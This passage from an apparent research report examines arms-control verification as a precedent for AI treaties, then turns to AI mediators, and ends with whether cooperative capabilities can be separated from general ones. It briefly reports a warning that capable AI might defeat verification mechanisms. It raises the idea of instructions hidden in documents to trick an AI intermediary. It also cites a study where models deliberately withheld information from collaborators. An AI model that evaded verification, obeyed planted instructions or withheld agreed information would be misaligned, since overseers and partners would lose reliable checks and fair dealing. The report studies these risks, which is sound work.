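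Successful verification also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. Twenty-six years after it came into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, but the United States later left the treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* also reports that governments had abandoned the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

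A verification method can therefore go unused, like the tools without buyers discussed earlier, and a funder should discount its value by the chance that no political opportunity comes. The funder could avoid wasting research by waiting until governments are willing, but the opportunity may pass before the method is ready.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but inspectors can't use them to check whether a closed container holds a warhead. Measuring the radiation from the container would help. But a detailed measurement would also reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged, which its owner wants to keep secret.

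An information barrier hides the measurement from the inspector and passes on only the conclusion. A detector inside a sealed housing records the radiation, a simple computer compares the reading with a stored standard, and the inspector sees a green or red light. The standard can be a list of attributes, such as plutonium above a certain mass, or a template recorded from a reference warhead. An owner could satisfy a list of attributes with a lump of plutonium that isn't a weapon. A template is harder to fool, but the inspector first has to be convinced that the reference warhead is genuine.

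The two sides also have to trust the device. The owner fears that it secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector fears that the owner can switch the light to green. As a precaution, the owner can build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which others to take apart. Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes apart three of the unused ones. If the owner rigs all ten, the inspector is sure to find out. The owner's best plan for cheating is to rig two, which gets a rigged device into use undetected about 13% of the time.

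Russian, American, British and Norwegian specialists have worked on such systems, but no arms treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a warhead. Treaties have used simpler methods with the same aim. Under New START, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the objects without seeing their technical details. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the United States designed a sensor during the INF negotiations that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without exposing the design of permitted ones.

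### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman think this exposure problem is the main reason countries so rarely limit their arms. Countries could all save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, and any country could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the inspectors could then discover its weak points, as in the earlier territorial dispute.

Their model has a country that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Let *λ* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *k* its cost, and *G* the country's gain from success. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the benefit that the agreement creates, all of which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, the country has no reason to cheat as long as

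[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, and the left side is the expected loss of the reward. The first *λ* is on the left because success also ends the agreement, since a country that has acquired new weapons wants its rival to know. With *λ* = 0.2, *k* = 1, *G* = 60 and *S* = 20, the right side is 11 and the left side is 4 + 16*τ*. Monitoring must therefore have at least a 44% chance of exposing an attempt.

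Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because a rival that learns too much would rather use the information in an attack or an arms race than keep to the agreement. If the maximum is 60%, any level of monitoring between 44% and 60% can work. If it is 35%, no agreement can work. In their model, without a maximum, the two sides could always reach a deal by improving the monitoring, however great the temptation to cheat.

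The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the theory. Spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction, so the great powers agreed to limit battleships without requiring inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have exposed what a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In Iraq, the trade-off contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was still hiding weapons.

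Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their explanation of the Iraq case is disputed, since the usual account is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

One way around the trade-off is to monitor from outside. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and the superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites can monitor a country without its consent, but they can also find targets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) reports that by the 1980s American forces were using them for precision strikes and Soviet forces were using them for targeting data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology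 doesn't always make arms control easier, because it may also improve espionage. Seismographs are more robust to misuse, because they reveal where an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but little else that would help an attacker.

### Technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe argue that how bad the trade-off is depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. That access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

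| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material |
| **Wide use** | Agreements possible with few or no inspections, as with warships | Agreements almost always fail, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases were both hard to distinguish and widely used: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no formal verification, and Baker and colleagues observe that states have notoriously violated it. The pattern is striking, but Vaynman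 and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and five cases is a small sample.

Vaynman and Volpe also give a different explanation for the success of the 1972 missile talks. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets. By the 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made verification easier, independently of any improvement in satellites. If they are right, a funder can help cooperation by supporting changes to the technology being controlled as well as better monitoring. For example, a chip designer could make chips for training large AI models visibly different from chips for games.

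Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, so they predict that attempts to control military AI will fail. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, although other countries would then notice a violation only after it had done damage. But their prediction applies best to rules that permit civilian AI and ban military AI. A rule that covers every very large training run, whatever its purpose, doesn't require inspectors to tell the two apart. Inspectors would still need access to data centres that hold many other people's secrets.

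### How far the precedent applies to AI

Baker is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe, largely because he considers the narrower problem of rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips. He argues that governments could reduce the main difficulties to ones that nuclear agreements have already overcome. To do so, they would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and an initial, incomplete verification system that they could strengthen later.

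Baker found that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement had no known major failures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because countries are known to have attempted few serious violations of those agreements. A system that misses a third of all violations would still catch three out of three about 30% of the time. Weaker systems failed in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, which all built secret nuclear facilities while inspectors were checking only the declared ones. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI training.

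Several nuclear verification practices could carry over to AI. Inspectors could account for AI chips as they now do for uranium, and this would be easier because few companies make advanced chips. Secrecy need not rule this out, since nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, models its chip monitoring on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses round-the-clock surveillance and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

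Other advantages of nuclear verification have no obvious equivalent in AI. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, but training a model leaves no such trace. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding hidden data centres. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while researchers have no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system won't cause harm.

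Software is also easy to copy. A country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a country that has trained one forbidden model can run copies on any suitable chips it can get. Inspectors who arrive late can still watch a country destroy its missiles, but they can't be sure it has deleted every copy of a model. An AI agreement therefore depends more on catching violations before training finishes.

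The pace of AI development makes verification harder. Thirty-seven years passed between the start of Vela and the signing of the comprehensive test ban treaty, and the physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same. Verifiers of AI agreements have to monitor training methods that change within a few years. Scher and Thiergart also warn that highly capable AI systems might learn to defeat the verification mechanisms, a risk that seismologists did not face.

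Nuclear rivals may also have had stronger reasons to agree. An article in War on the Rocks calls the analogy with AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. If a country believes that winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly, better verification won't remove its reason to keep racing.

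The nuclear record gives a charity a further reason to prefer proofs of a single fact over full access for inspectors, and to start before governments are ready to agree. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, later covered all declared facilities, and gained stronger powers to look for secret ones only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Inspectors of AI may not get a similar chance to learn from a near miss, because other countries could copy a dangerous model before anyone had strengthened the rules.

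## Mediators and trusted intermediaries

In a warhead inspection, an information barrier sees something one government won't show the other, and passes on only an agreed conclusion. That makes it a simple kind of mediator. Mediators for AI agents or people can also take on larger tasks:

- A delegated mediator makes decisions for the parties that choose to use it.
- An advisory mediator recommends moves or terms, and the parties decide whether to accept them.
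- A confidential intermediary examines secrets and reports only a conclusion that the parties agreed it could share.

Dafoe and colleagues include trusted mediators among the capabilities that may favour cooperation over coercion. Whether a mediator does so depends largely on who controls it.

### Delegating the decision

Suppose a mediator joins the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and A and B can each delegate to it or act alone. The mediator publishes its plan. If both players delegate, it will cooperate for both. If only one delegates, it will defect for that player. The table gives A's payoff first.

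| | B delegates | B cooperates alone | B defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates alone** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects alone** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players delegate, each gets 3. If B delegates and A defects, A gets 1. If B acts alone, delegating and defecting give A the same payoff. Cooperating without delegating is always worse for A than delegating. A therefore never does worse by delegating, and the same is true for B. Both defecting is still an equilibrium, because A gets 1 either way if B is certain to defect, but even a small chance that B will delegate gives A a reason to delegate.

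Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory. A mediated equilibrium is a plan for the mediator under which no player gains by withdrawing alone. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group of players can withdraw together and all do better. Tennenholtz reports in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that a symmetric game (one where the players' positions are interchangeable) has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff if, roughly, the gains can be divided so that no group could do better by acting separately.

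The theory assumes that the mediator reliably follows a plan everyone knows, and that nobody can pretend to delegate while acting alone. Whoever writes the plan also has to know the payoffs, which is often unrealistic.

### Mediators that learn

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside self-interested agents instead of assuming a fixed plan. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without a mediator, the trained agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate on behalf of both agents when both delegated, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegated alone.

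In larger groups, players can free-ride on a mediator. Suppose three players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. A mediator that only maximises its users' total payoff will contribute for them whenever at least two have delegated to it. If all three delegate, each gains 1. If one stays out, the other two gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3, so each player has a reason to stay out when the other two delegate.

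The mediator can solve this by contributing only 75% of the time when one player is missing. The outsider then gains 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as by joining. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to adjust its behaviour this way. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its users' total | Mediator that also deters free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
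| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In a repeated version with three players, the mediator that deterred free-riding was more effective when agents had less freedom to leave. It achieved 0.48 when agents could withdraw after every step and 0.99 when they had to delegate for ten steps at a time. The games were simple, the researchers already knew the best outcome, and the mediator had no interests of its own.

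Tewolde and colleagues also had language models propose and vote on mediators, as they did with contracts, and then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The models averaged 0.70, somewhat less than with contracts, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous under contracts, did better with mediators, at 0.86.

The weakest model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.24. It sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". In a simulated population that shifted towards the more successful models, mediation did as well as contracts, averaging close to 1. A mediator can therefore work well among capable agents but fail to help agents that don't delegate when they should.

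### Recommending a move

Advice alone can be enough when the parties mainly need to coordinate. In an example from Tennenholtz, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. If they choose different ones, the agent with the fast provider gets a payoff of 6 and the other gets 4. If both choose the fast one, they get 3 each, and if both choose the slow one, 2 each. A mediator can tell one agent to take the fast provider and the other the slow one. If each expects the other to follow this advice, neither gains by ignoring it.

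The mediator can also remove the need for that expectation. It promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first agent now does best by choosing the fast provider, and the second by choosing the slow one. They choose different providers, so the mediator pays nothing.

This doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is told to cooperate still gains by defecting. Tennenholtz notes that free promises can bring about only outcomes that are already equilibria. To make mutual cooperation stable, the mediator would have to actually pay each player at least 2, and these payments together would equal the whole gain from cooperating. An advisory mediator is therefore less powerful than a delegated one, but it leaves the final decision with the parties.

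### The Habermas Machine

People who disagree about politics often need acceptable wording more than they need a binding decision. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator for this task. The system, developed at Google DeepMind, is known as the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups of up to five people, who spend about 15 minutes on each question:

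1. Each person writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, such as 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The group ranks the leading drafts and writes criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements, and the group chooses between the best of these and the original winner.

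In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI presented the majority's position better, but there was no significant difference in how well it included the minority's. Groups became less divided after AI-mediated discussion, but not after discussion without a mediator. The researchers found similar results in a sample chosen to match the British population, although this replication was not independent.

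The machine's speed may matter more than the 56%. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the machine took seconds where human mediators took several minutes. They attribute most of its success to the simulated election, not to the drafting. The initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements written after the criticisms gave the minority extra weight. The team also found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' opinions.

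A mediator can improve a discussion without changing anyone's position on the issue. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial of a chat assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change. A funder worried about AI persuasion might therefore prefer this kind of assistant to one that moves people's opinions closer together.

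### Objections to AI-made consensus

Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want discussion to be steered towards consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. A compromise that everyone mildly accepts may also hide a conflict that people need to face.

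Another objection is that participants never talk to one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may do little to build trust or empathy, and that an agreed policy might fail in practice without them. But they point out that people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them. The machine also doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so a group that starts with the same false belief may agree on it.

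A statement that pleases a thousand people could be too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and finally combining the ten results. This would take 111 statements, but each would summarise only ten opinions or statements, so people could check it. However, a view held by two people at every table could disappear in the first round, even though 200 people hold it.

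Participants still have to read and write throughout the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main remaining limit on such systems and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the result would depend on how well each representative understood the person it spoke for.

### Examining secrets and forgetting them

A confidential intermediary can help when a party must reveal a secret to make a deal but would lose by revealing it to the other side. Suppose an inventor offers a manufacturer a secret process. Half of such processes are worth 100 to the manufacturer and the rest are worthless. An inventor whose process works could earn 60 from it elsewhere. A manufacturer that can't tell which processes work would pay at most 50, so inventors with working processes refuse, and only worthless processes remain for sale. Showing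 the process would prove that it works, but the manufacturer could then copy it without paying.

A non-disclosure agreement is the usual solution, but it protects the inventor only if they can detect and prove a breach. Researchers have proposed having AI systems inside secure hardware inspect the process instead. The hardware proves to both sides which program it is running. The AI reads the description, tests the process on the manufacturer's data, and reports whether it works. It then erases what it has read, which a human expert couldn't do. If the process works, the two sides can trade at 80, and each gains 20. If they don't agree on a price, the manufacturer has learned only that the process works.

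Even one-word reports can together reveal too much if the manufacturer can keep asking questions. For example, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a seller's lowest acceptable price if it is a whole number from 1 to 100. The parties therefore have to agree in advance which questions the AI may answer, and how many.

The method also works better for facts the AI can test than for what people say they want. In the earlier car sale, an intermediary could take the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's limit of 60 and set the price halfway between, at 80. But a seller who falsely claimed a limit of 90 would get 95. An inventor might also hide instructions in the documents to trick the AI into giving a favourable report. If attackers can break the hardware, as Baker and colleagues expect of current versions, an intermediary that handles many companies' secrets would be an attractive target.

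### The power of the intermediary

Using a delegated mediator is voluntary, but this protects users less than it seems to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 2 when both delegate. The mediator's owner could charge each of them slightly less than 2 and keep almost all of the gain. An owner who favoured A could instead have the mediator apply A's greedy rule from the first section. B would still delegate, because that rule leaves B slightly better off than defecting would.

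Competition may not bring down a mediator's fees. Suppose two players each earn 3 by cooperating through a mediator that charges each of them 1.5, leaving each with 1.5. If a free rival appears, a player who switches alone gets only 1, because each mediator defects when only one player uses it. Both would gain by switching together, but neither will switch first. A regulator could require mediators to treat users of approved rivals as their own. A player could then switch alone and keep the full 3.

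People can also come under pressure to join. Suppose A and B have cooperated for years without a mediator and get 3 each. If B now delegates, the mediator will defect against A unless A joins too. A gets at most 1 by staying out and has to pay the fee to get close to 3 again. So even if joining never leaves A worse off than staying out, it can leave A worse off than before the mediator existed.

Some pressure is necessary to prevent free-riding, but a mediator that sees only who has delegated can't tell a free-rider from someone who stays out to protect their privacy. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses mediators that can also respond to what outsiders do. Such a mediator could cooperate with outsiders who cooperate, but a participant who had delegated would then have a reason to leave the mediator and exploit those outsiders.

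Advisory mediators have less direct power, but they can still be biased. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence on the result. Whoever sets the voting rule can also change the outcome, for example by giving minorities more weight. Even a fair vote can't select the statement a group would have preferred if the AI never drafts it.

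Outside inspection is a partial remedy. The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows two short rules, so anyone can check its program, and secure hardware can confirm that this program is the one running. A language model's judgement is much harder to inspect. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the system predicts they would vote, so that they can correct it. Participants couldn't use this to tell whether the drafts were slanted, because that would require independent tests with many different groups.

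### Mediation and the three criteria

Mediators compare well with unilateral commitment devices on asymmetric benefit, because they can act only for those who choose to use them. But they can still harm outsiders, who have no such choice. Two bidders at an auction, for example, could have the same mediator keep both their bids low, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. With a public mediator, regulators at least have one place to look for collusion. A confidential intermediary could make it harder to detect, because the feature that protects an inventor's secret could also erase the evidence of a cartel.

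How safe a mediator is from misuse depends mostly on its owner, and users can't easily leave once everyone relies on the same mediator. The safest designs have short published rules, are easy to leave and are compatible with rival mediators. But making it easy to leave can make a mediator less effective, since the learning mediator did much better when agents had to stay for ten steps.

Mediation looks less neglected than verification between rivals. By 2008, Tennenholtz had already described brokers and network routers as powerful mediators. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could coordinate drivers' routes so that all drivers benefit and want to take part, and companies that run such apps have an obvious reason to find out. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and in 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. *Bringing AI participation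 down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the OpenAI projects and calls for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

Commercial demand is weaker for mediators that can't favour their owners. A platform that earns money by steering customers has little reason to publish its rules or make it easy to switch to a rival. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund work such as tools for collective decisions by vast populations. A charity would probably add more by paying for independent tests of bias, or for standards that let rival mediators work together, than by building another general-purpose mediator.

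## Can cooperative capabilities be advanced separately from general ones?

Building a mediator that follows two published rules doesn't make any AI system more intelligent, but training an agent to negotiate might. Negotiation involves planning ahead, reading terms and predicting reactions, which are useful for almost everything an agent does, including extortion. If every gain in cooperative skill brought an equal gain in all other skills, funders couldn't use this difference to decide which cooperative capabilities to develop first.

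### What separation requires

Work on cooperation is separable if it raises cooperative ability by more than it raises general capability or coercive skill. General capability means how well a system performs ordinary tasks such as reasoning, mathematics and answering questions. The three quantities have no common unit, but the usual trend across AI systems gives a way to convert between them. Suppose that each extra point of general capability normally brings half a point each on tests of cooperation and coercion. The table compares three made-up projects.

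| Project | Cooperation | General capability | Coercion | Cooperation beyond the trend | Coercion beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | +16 | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| Y | +6 | +2 | +1 | +5 | 0 |
| Z | +6 | +2 | +9 | +5 | +8 |

Project X would improve cooperation the most, but four-fifths of that gain would come with any equally capable system, and companies will probably build one anyway. Project Z would improve cooperation without advancing general capabilities, but it would also make AI better at coercion. Only Project Y would improve cooperation without doing much to advance either, which is what advocates of differential development want.

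It isn't certain that any project can advance cooperative capabilities separately from general ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation still invites work on how far cooperative capabilities can be developed differentially, under *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a high-priority item on its list of research to fund.

### Competition as a teacher

Dafoe and colleagues see the main difficulty in how agents learn. Agents learn well from competition between groups because their rivals improve along with them, so the problems keep getting slightly harder. To win, group members must divide the work, share information and trust one another. They also gain by misleading the other group and calling its bluffs. Training rewards whatever wins, so agents may learn both sets of skills together.

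Dafoe and colleagues (2020) say only that cooperative and coercive skills may be hard to separate, and they argue mainly from biological and cultural evolution, where nobody chose which skills developed. Language models also learn much about cooperation from human writing without having to beat a rival group, though the same writing is full of deception. But the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cooperate because each could extort the other. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether developers could train agents under competition and pass on mainly the cooperative gains, but they leave the question open.

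### Measuring what is left over

AI safety researchers faced a similar problem earlier, because safety work can also improve general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) called these side effects "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by better estimating how likely it is to be right, or by being more honest. Knowing more facts is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on the other two. Negotiation could similarly be divided into general capabilities, such as arithmetic and planning, and specifically cooperative ones, such as keeping to a deal.

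Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers measure how a method affects both its safety goal and general capability. One objection is that some problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to advance capability to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected problems can be studied without advancing capability, and that safety researchers can wait for others to make the general advances.

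Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this concern into a statistical test, which works as follows:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general capability and put them on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Among 26 chat models, this combination captured about 71% of the variation, and it gives each model a capability score.
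3. Rank the models by capability score and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers satisfy people's preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. Squaring 0.787 shows that one ranking accounts for 62% of the variation in the other. A developer could change the remaining 38% without changing general capability. At a correlation of 0.4, the remaining share is 84%.

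The part of a benchmark score that general capabilities don't explain may be noise instead of a distinct ability. A benchmark that graded models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero and would pass as independent of general capabilities. The correlations also reflect how developers have trained models so far, so they can't show what would happen if someone trained a model specifically to cooperate. Still, Ren and colleagues found that arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would be independent of capability, which is a reason to test the 2020 paper's list of promising cooperative capabilities before relying on it.

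### Two contests with unfamiliar partners

The test needs a benchmark that measures cooperation, and the organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest tried to provide one. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) state in *Melting Pot Contest* that the contest's purpose was to promote differential progress on cooperative intelligence, "to the extent that this is possible". Teams trained agents for four simulated worlds. In one, called Clean Up, a group does well only if its members spend some time on communal cleaning instead of collecting rewards. The organisers then placed the agents among unfamiliar agents in 51 new scenarios. A team's agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best existing agents.

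A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, not the welfare of everyone present. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which agents could achieve their goals while promoting everyone's welfare, but agents could also earn rewards in other ways. The winning team used hand-written rules tailored to each world.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries to find out which abilities the scores depended on. They used seven of the 16 labels that recorded whether each scenario required abilities such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. For each entry, they estimated a base chance of success when an ability wasn't required, and a separate chance for each ability when it was. Multiplying the seven chances that apply to a scenario gives the predicted score. The table applies this formula to two invented entries.

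| Entry | Base chance | Chance when reciprocity is required | Score with no requirement | Score with reciprocity required | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

P wins the contest even though Q is better at reciprocity and does slightly better when a scenario requires it. The real entries showed a similar pattern. High scorers had higher base chances, while some low scorers were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues warn that their estimates for some abilities are imprecise because few scenarios required those abilities, and they left out entries whose scores the method predicted poorly. Still, a contest meant to reward cooperation apparently favored general competence. A funder who paid for higher Melting Pot scores might therefore have ended up with project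 X.

The 2024 Concordia contest controlled for general capability much better. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, all 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2. They submitted only the code around it, which could store memories, make calculations or structure the model's decisions. The agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, decided whether to strike, and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders.

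The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five entries did significantly better than a standard "rational" agent. Their results suggest that developers can improve cooperation without a more capable model, although the added code may have improved planning in general. Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the 14 new ones, a sign that their agents had learned the practice scenarios too closely.

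The best entries differed most clearly from the rational agent in their ability to persuade. This ability is also useful for deception, so the best designs may resemble project Z more than project Y.

### Do more capable language models cooperate more?

Both contests compared agents that people had designed to do well with strangers. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) compared eight language models as their developers released them. Each run used ten copies of one model. Each copy held different pieces of information and needed four pieces to complete a task. Agents lost nothing by sharing, since they kept the information they sent, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed and sharing everything it was asked for.

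The correlation between tasks completed and general capability was only 0.16. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship. The measure of capability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. In tests by Ren and colleagues, that rating had a correlation of only 0.621 with their broader capability score.

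Yadav and colleagues then automated half of each exchange. In one version, software made all the requests, so the models only had to share pieces and submit finished tasks. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The figures are percentages of the simple program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
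|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

If the middle column measures willingness to share and the last measures competence, the two are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.2. OpenAI's o3 was highly competent but shared little, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was much less competent. The researchers attribute the low figures in the middle column to models withholding or delaying information, and the models' written reasoning included deliberate decisions to do so. Puzzlingly, o3-mini answered 95% of requests in normal runs but completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests for it. The volume of automatic requests may have confused the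 model, so the drop may not be due to reluctance to share.

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and willingness to share is a tendency. Tendencies may be easier to separate from general capability than skills are, because changing one needn't teach a model anything new. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) supports this with its finding that models from different companies played competitive games in similar ways but differed in how often they cooperated. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% to 6.3% for two recent small OpenAI models. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less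 when bargaining, so one tendency may not predict another well.

A model can have a strong tendency to cooperate without being good at it. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner but in only 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, so any defector could have exploited it. A benchmark that counts cooperative moves would rank the most exploitable models highest. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also found that some models cooperated unconditionally, however many past rounds they could see. But when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could see 80 past rounds instead of one, its cooperation rate fell from 99% to 25%.

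### Reasoning models and public goods

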